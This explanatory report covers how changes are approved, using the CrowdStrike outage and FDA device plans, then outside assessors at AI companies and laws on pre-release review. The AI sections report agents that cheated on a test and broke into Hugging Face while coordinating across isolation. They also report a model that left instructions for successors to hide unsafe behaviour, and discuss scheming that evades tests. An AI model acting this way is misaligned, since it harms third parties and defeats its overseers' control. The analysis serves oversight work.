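CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Updates went to all customers at the same time, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*, so more than 100,000 computers crashed for every minute the file was available. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. By DORA's measures, CrowdStrike had undone the change in 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July, ten days later, for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

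A change approval board would probably have approved the file, because it would have looked like a routine update. It had passed validation, and four earlier files of the same type had worked. To review 10 to 12 files a day properly, the board would have had to meet daily, and delaying a file would have left customers exposed to the attack it was meant to detect. But loading the file onto a few of the company's own computers would very likely have revealed the fault within minutes.

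The CrowdStrike outage supports DORA's advice to use testing and gradual release more than it supports approval boards. It also shows that automated checks can all pass when their authors share a mistake. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that content files had not received the same quality checks as code, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). The company had classified the files as configuration data, which made sense technically, but a mistake in either the files or the code could crash the same computers.

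CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. The company also added tests that put something other than a wildcard in every field. It now tests each new set of criteria separately, then releases it to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each group to collect data. Customers can choose when and where the files arrive, and by July 2025 they could set different schedules for test systems and critical ones, according to Euronews (2025).

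CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* says the sensor can now also detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch to a safe mode. This helps with recovering computers, which had taken much longer than withdrawing the file. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. The firms can examine the process for approving files, though they cannot review a dozen files a day.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

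The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a company changes an already reviewed medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers of machine-learning software, who may want to retrain it whenever new patient data arrive.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, a pre-approved change plan for a medical device. The company submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

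- **Description of modifications.** The company lists specific changes that it expects to make and can test. It also states whether updates will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** The company sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. It must fix the pass mark for each test in advance.
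- **Impact assessment.** The company compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device, considers how the changes might affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrated an early version of the idea with hypothetical software for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Too many false alarms can lead nurses to ignore real ones, so the manufacturer wants permission to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

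Suppose the plan sets two conditions for an update (the figures are invented). The update must produce fewer false alarms than the authorised version, and the manufacturer must be 95% confident that the update detects at least 90% of emergencies. For simplicity, the manufacturer treats the second condition as met if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is at least 90%.

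The manufacturer retrains the software and tests it on recordings of 400 emergencies. It detects 368, or 92%. The approximate confidence interval is

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) = 0.92 ± 0.027

or about 89.3% to 94.7%. The update fails, although its measured result is above 90%. If it also detects 92% in a new test with 1,600 emergencies, the interval narrows to about 90.7% to 93.3%. Provided that false alarms have also fallen, the manufacturer can release the update without returning to the FDA.

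In such a protocol, the basis for comparison and the test data matter a great deal. If each version may detect one percentage point fewer emergencies than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 92% to 82% without any update failing the test. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA reviewed, or setting a fixed minimum as in the example, prevents this. A company that tries 20 versions on the same recordings may also find one that passes by luck, so it needs recordings that it has not already used to choose between versions.

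Some changes fall outside any plan for this alarm. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer later finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new review, because nurses would use a prediction differently from an alarm and the agreed tests did not measure how well the software predicts. It would also need one to sell the alarm for home use, because the patients and the people responding would be different. In general, a plan must keep the device within its intended use. An update that fails the agreed tests is not approved either, and a company usually has to ask the FDA before rewriting the plan.

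The manufacturer still tests its own updates, just as Boeing's delegated engineers checked their own company's designs. But the FDA has agreed the standard before anyone knows the result, which leaves less to the judgement of employees under pressure to approve. The agency can inspect the company's records afterwards, but it does not see each update before patients rely on it, so the protection depends on the quality of the tests it accepted at the start.

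### When a change needs a new approval

A standing approval covers future changes of a described kind. It works best when the harm from a mistake is small and reversible, and when tests predict how the change will behave. A new colour for a button on a shopping site meets all these conditions. The changes below are harder to approve this way.

| Change | Can the harm be undone? | Worst plausible harm | Do tests predict the behaviour? | Suitable approval |
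|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content file for security software | Yes, but slowly | Severe, because millions of machines share the software | Well, if the maker runs the actual file | Standing, with testing and staged release of every file |
| Retrained hospital alarm, same purpose | Not for a patient already harmed | Death of a patient | Fairly well, if recordings resemble real patients | Standing, within limits agreed in advance |
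| Same alarm, now predicting instability | Not for a patient already harmed | Death of a patient | Not with the agreed tests | New |
| MCAS moving the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | No | Loss of an aircraft | Poorly, because much depended on startled pilots | New |

A software change should count as reversible only if the harm it could cause can be undone. An engineer can restore the old version of a hospital alarm in minutes, but that will not help a patient whose emergency the new version missed. For the same reason, a canary release, which gives an update to a small group of users first, does little to justify a risky medical update. It limits the number of people harmed but still exposes the first group to the danger.

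When harm is severe and permanent, a standing approval depends almost entirely on the tests. The alarm qualifies for one because the company can test each new version on thousands of recorded emergencies before any patient depends on it. Boeing had no comparable set of records of pilots reacting to a failed sensor, so no pass mark set in advance could have replaced a new review of MCAS.

Someone also has to decide whether a change falls within the standing approval, and the implementer's own staff may play down a new feature, as Boeing's did with MCAS. An automatic rule can make some of these decisions instead. CrowdStrike's file of 19 July was the first to use the template's 21st field, which software could easily have detected. A rule that sent any first use of a feature to a human reviewer would have stopped the file, while letting through routine updates that used only features proven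 in practice.

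## Release decisions and outside assessors at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for release. Like JPMorgan and Boeing, they employ many of the people who know enough to review their products. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, began admitting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff.

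As in public works, an assessor can hold up a release after a bad finding only if the company needs its approval, not just its advice. An assessor without that power but with a right to publish can still issue a report, and customers, investors and lawmakers can react to it.

### Who decides inside the companies

Developers typically assess a model in two stages, according to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025). Internal teams first test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into secure computer systems, and then whether its safeguards are good enough.

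At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, several teams share this work, overseen by a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's leadership rotates every year, according to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that month, the committee made recommendations, the chief executive or his delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Rotation may bring in fresh views, but OpenAI had also been losing experienced leaders. It reassigned the head of its catastrophic-risk team in July 2024, and his successor had left the post by the following April.

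Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its assessment in risk reports. Other reviewers inside the company examined at least part of the February 2026 report. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, had a similar rule in its 2025 framework. If a model reached one of the framework's danger levels, an internal governance body had to accept the case that it was safe before general release.

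Each company writes the standard, applies it and appoints the reviewer, and it can revise the standard when a model is about to miss it. At OpenAI, the committee could only advise an executive who was also responsible for the company's growth. The US Navy's technical authority has more power, because a programme manager cannot relax a submarine's requirements without its agreement.

Executives can still refuse a release, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI said that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Giving up a launch is expensive, so the decision suggests that internal tests influence release decisions.

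Outsiders can see whether OpenAI sells the model, but they have only OpenAI's account of the reason for its decision. Without the test results and the pass mark, they can't tell how badly the model failed or whether earlier models would have failed the same test. One refusal also doesn't show how often executives have released a model against their reviewers' advice. A company that shelves a public release may still let its own staff use the model.

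### The terms of outside testing

An outside team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team later became METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It warned that it could not reliably judge the launch version's risky capabilities without testing that version and training it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this warning and also quotes METR describing its early work for companies as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits.

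By 2025 outside testing was common, but each company chose how much to disclose about it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes for AI safety and three private testers, including METR. Another company preferred not to name the organisations that had tested its model.

Some outside testers have had no access to a model before its release, others have had less than a week, and a few have had more than 20 working days. In a few days, a tester can do little more than run a prepared set of questions. With a month, the tester can design new questions for the model, find mistakes in the set-up and rerun the tests.

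METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written case for a model's safety. METR (2025) reports that Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a pilot report that year. For the next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its case. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

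In this kind of check, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, the assessor asks whether the developer's own work supports its conclusions. In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the assessor uses independent methods. As with bridge designs, a separate analysis is more likely to expose a shared assumption.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how little investigators can do with a few days of access. In July, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's governance, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack.

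OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. Mother Jones reported that they had two days on site and then two more visits, six days in total. If all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

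METR and Redwood also tried a form of embedded assessment at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their computers could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary, that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and that the researchers were not free to disclose the removals.

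The pilot was therefore mostly advisory. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its active safeguards, but they had not verified this. Readers of the summary have to rely on the company's word that it fixed the flaws, which was the last and most important step.

Payment is less of a problem for METR than for a commercial reviewer. METR says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can turn down work from a developer. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is closer to a bridge designer hiring the checker. Anthropic pays Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other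 significant business with the companies they assess.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Testing a model shortly before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise during development. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught it. By the time a company has a version to release, its employees and automated systems may have been using the model for months.

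A model can be riskier in internal use than as a public product. Apollo Research notes that a company may let its own models change code, execute commands and work with critical systems before anyone has fully assessed the models. A customer's chatbot usually has none of these permissions.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused access to an internal model that could work unaided for long periods. It gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. Models like this have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and tests designed for short tasks may not reveal those actions. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

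Training can also remove the evidence of a problem without removing the problem. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about what it calls scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass a final test only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing obviously wrong while being watched, and its developers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. If either condition is not met, testers have a chance of catching it.

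A model may not have both of these properties from the start. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint may reveal a bad tendency that a later one hides. Suppose a model at its halfway checkpoint reasons about deceiving its trainers in 5% of test conversations. The developers then train it on examples of better behaviour, and the rate falls to 0.1%. A tester who runs 200 conversations is almost certain to see at least one case at the halfway checkpoint, but has only an 18% chance at the end. The training may have worked, or the model may now hide its reasoning, and the final test cannot distinguish the two.

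While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI noticed that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI had shown that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Another reason to look at the training is that developers may respond to each alarming behavior they see by adding data that discourages it. Any one correction can be sensible, but after enough of them the developers have in effect selected the model for looking good on whatever they were watching. An assessor who knows what they corrected, and how often, can judge how much to trust a clean result.

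Apollo's case is far from proven. Apollo writes that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It adds that nobody has yet seen such a schemer outside experiments, so assessors do not know how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also has an interest in the demand for these assessments because it intends to carry them out itself. But the cases at OpenAI do not depend on the theory of scheming, and they show that some failures appear well before release.

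Assessing the training might also delay a release less than testing the final model does, because an assessor can examine checkpoints while training continues. Tests of the final model have to fit between the end of training and the launch.

### Access and trade secrets

Apollo proposes three kinds of access for an assessor of training. They expose different secrets, and the most useful protection differs too:

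| What the assessor examines | What it could reveal | Secrets at risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, by testing them | A tendency that later disappears from view | Large amounts of the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy | Work on the company's computers, with limits on what leaves them |
| Training data and the model's attempts at training tasks | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Methods that fit in a few sentences | Non-disclosure agreements; old training runs or small samples |
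| Records of the developers' corrections | Whether repeated fixes have hidden a problem | Fewer, if the company removes details first | A common format, with redactions |

A company can protect secrets that are valuable only in bulk by limiting how much an outside assessor can export. If a competitor would need a million samples of a model's reasoning to copy the model, and the company's software lets an assessor export 100 a day, stealing enough would take more than 27 years. But no software can stop an assessor from remembering a clever training method, so the company has to rely on a contract and on trust to protect secrets of that kind.

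An assessor can accept less access to reduce the risk, but this makes the assessment less thorough. In a cautious arrangement, the assessor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the results. Apollo thinks companies should start with this right away. An assessor who can question the checkpoints directly learns more, because they can base each question on earlier answers. For training data, the assessor could send instructions for an automated search and receive only the scores, but Apollo expects that assessors would almost certainly need to see some of the raw data to make the search work well.

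Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident. In a 2026 pilot with AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, Google arranged for an evaluator to test a model using prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google's researchers expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

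AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The higher levels require deep access to non-public information. A company and its critics can both use such a scale to describe how much confidence an audit justifies, since a clean result from a week of outside testing is much weaker evidence than one from a year spent with the training records.

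Apollo thinks other industries have solved the problem of giving outsiders deep access to trade secrets. Financial auditors see information that could move share prices, and chip factories make designs for competing customers. The comparison with auditors is good but incomplete, because auditing firms can lose their licence and most of their clients if they leak information. A small research organisation whose staff might later join a rival developer has to earn trust in another way.

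### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

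Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (its internal design), which an assessor could pass on in a few sentences.

METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what it removed. These terms give METR much stronger publication rights than its terms at OpenAI did in the summer.

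Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is creating three levels:

- **First level.** Evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second level.** They receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- **Third level.** They also have access similar to an employee's. Only METR has reached this level.

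SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic can keep the result private, so the review is advice until the company agrees to publish it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Anthropic said an outside evaluator should have expertise, independence from the company, enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Among the evaluators Anthropic uses, SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish, and Accenture's business with Anthropic makes it less independent. METR comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although Anthropic chose it and could presumably choose someone else next time.

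UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. METR's team may get a similar view of daily work, but it works at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it, while bank examiners have legal powers and the backing of a regulator that can order changes.

The team is also small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that a team with an employee's access also has as much to read as an employee, and that a team that spends its time keeping up with internal documents has little left for its own tests. Krell's firm sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation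 supports his point about the amount of reading.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic's example. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. It described the work as supporting its commitments under the White House accord on independent assessments.

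thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes the main terms from OpenAI and the assessors:

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, records of corrections, monitoring systems |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
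| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough and broad enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's software |

These questions go well beyond testing a finished model. METR can look for failures in the training run and, within the limits of the agreement, decide for itself what to examine. Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

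The engagements are short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a second engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

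Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, which matters most for the claim about internal use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tried to get round its safeguards in three weeks of a year, and Apollo examined 12 of the 52 weeks, picked at random. Apollo would have a 45% chance of missing all three. It could then truthfully report that it had found no attempts, and readers might take this to cover the whole year. It is therefore important that Apollo's reports state, as planned, which questions it could not assess.

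OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. The same principle applies when OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential information from a report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects that conclusion.

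Under a further restriction, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the system's logs if it has access to them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its findings, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

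This rule is defensible because a casual remark can be wrong, and a company should have a chance to correct it. But it also lets the company decide whether a true remark counts as evidence when no document supports it. Under a similar rule, the NTSB would have needed the reviewing engineer's firm to confirm his account of the Miami footbridge check.

The announced agreements let outside assessors report their findings but do not give them the power to stop a release. Apollo's two public reports could embarrass OpenAI, as expert reviews can embarrass the US Army Corps of Engineers, although the Corps has to answer its reviewers in writing. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it can only advise on those models. Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, who want to fix problems during training, though it also plans to publish what it learns.

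OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But the software it will use at OpenAI is its own product, so a good working relationship with OpenAI could be worth a lot to it.

### The promise of "employee-like" access

Altman's September promise was of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Several critics said that the November agreements fell far short of it, and the comparison with Anthropic's arrangement supports them:

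| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo may suggest others |
| Grounds for withholding | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property |
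| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions, with redactions of confidential information |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee would learn what colleagues are worried about. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports the criticism and OpenAI's answer.

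Approved contacts can answer an assessor's questions, but the assessor may not know what to ask. Von Arx argued that employees reveal blind spots. In the NASA and Boeing cases, too, the most important warnings came from engineers outside the formal decision. A company's list of approved contacts will tend to leave such people out, even unintentionally.

In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessing team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's agreement was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, thezvi argued. Transluce's planned second stage would partly address this, because it covers how test results affect release decisions.

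In reply, OpenAI said that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting what they learn informally confirmed. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to its most sensitive tools and models, chosen to match the claims they were checking.

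The reply is a better defence of the programme as a first step than of Altman's promise. Someone who needs permission to speak to most colleagues does not have an ordinary employee's access. Still, the agreements let outsiders see training records that most earlier testers could not, and METR can search a large training run for failures that OpenAI may not know about. A narrow assessment with good evidence may find more than a broad one in which six people try to read everything.

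Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried that findings could leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as its talks with METR went on. METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessors disclose limits on their access. Anthropic eventually agreed to much of this, although it had trade secrets similar to OpenAI's.

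### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Assessors who rely on interviews with staff also need those staff to feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

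Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. All three researchers suspected the stated reasons were a pretext.

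OpenAI denied this, saying that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but it could give them to the people it dismissed, as Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to do.

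Whichever account is right, employees at OpenAI now know that contact with an outside assessor can be involved when someone loses a job. Some of Boeing's delegated engineers had a similar worry. A researcher who is unsure what they are allowed to tell an assessor will probably answer the question asked and volunteer nothing else.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside assessors and to explain clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The list of approved contacts partly meets the request, because employees on it know they may talk to Apollo. The safest course for everyone else under the November terms is to say nothing until OpenAI has joined the conversation.

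## Laws and bills that put a review before an AI release

Embedded assessors can examine a model only because its developer agreed to it. A law can make a review compulsory, but the laws and bills so far differ widely in what the reviewer may do. Some reviewers only receive information about a model, while others audit its developer periodically. Under some American proposals, officials could block a release themselves or ask a court to block it. Chinese officials can already keep a service from launching.

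### China's review before public launch

China's system grew out of a milder one. Under a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, companies had to file details with the government within ten working days of starting a service. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* takes this deadline as a sign that officials first saw filing as registration after launch rather than as a licence. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed requiring a security assessment of every generative AI service before launch. Baidu, Xiaomi and other companies objected. The final rules, issued that July, required the assessment only for public services in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions.

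According to the translation in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the developer does the testing itself and submits a report with its application. The standard names more than 30 risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some, such as biased answers and leaks of personal data, also worry regulators in other countries. Others involve what a model may tell users about China's political system and history.

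Developers need at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. Without the last set, a model could do well by refusing almost everything. Provincial officials review the application, then national officials review it again. The consultancy estimates this takes three to six months. A company whose app simply connects to a model that already has a filing needs only a provincial registration, which takes two to three months.

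By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added 124 more in July and August 2026, and its notices for the year bring the total to about 1,100, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services*. If 62 applications succeed each month, the average for July and August, and each takes three to six months, then at any time officials are reviewing about 190 to 370 applications that will eventually succeed.

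China can handle this many reviews partly because developers do most of the work themselves. The totals include only completed filings, so they do not show how many services officials turned away, how many applicants gave up, or whether the reviews made the remaining services safer. The review also applies only to public launches, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without one, although some of the most serious incidents at American companies began with internal models.

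The rules for updates are less clear. AppInChina, which sells services to foreign firms entering China, says in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) needs a full filing. That requirement separates a new model from an app that uses an existing one, but it does not settle how much a developer can change its own model before it must file again.

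### Reports, audits and the power to withdraw

The European Union does not require approval before a release, but its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The power to order a withdrawal is much stronger than a right to information, but people may already have used the model by the time the Commission acts. If the developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

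American states have mostly asked developers for information. A federal draft from June 2026 would require a public report on risks before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model, much as recent state laws do, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Publishing the report meets the requirement, so the developer can release the model the same day.

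Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. California also passed laws in 2026 on independent verification and on auditors. An annual audit is better suited to checking a developer's procedures than its models. A company that releases a new version every six weeks will release eight or nine between audits, and may have replaced most of them before an auditor arrives. The auditor can still check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether executives overruled the staff who ran them.

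### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government tests models before release only when developers agree. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Next Web reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards so testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. CAISI cannot delay a release, and companies can withdraw at any time.

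In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up another voluntary framework. Under it, developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

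Ten days later the government took another route and issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

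So the United States had no licensing system, but its government could still stop a release without a published standard or a deadline. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable oversight" and its standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

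In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary but left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called this approach "self-policing", and a signatory that ignores an auditor breaks no law. The accord may have encouraged some reviews, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to it.

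### What the federal proposals would allow

Several members of Congress want a compulsory review. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the strictest detailed proposal, the American AI Security Act, in the House on 10 November. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would also get information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

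The NSA would have 30 days and could extend that by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would also require companies to submit models to the NSA at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a full year of minimum fines would total less than 0.4% of that revenue. The NSA could offer guidance, but the company would not have to follow it or wait for approval, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

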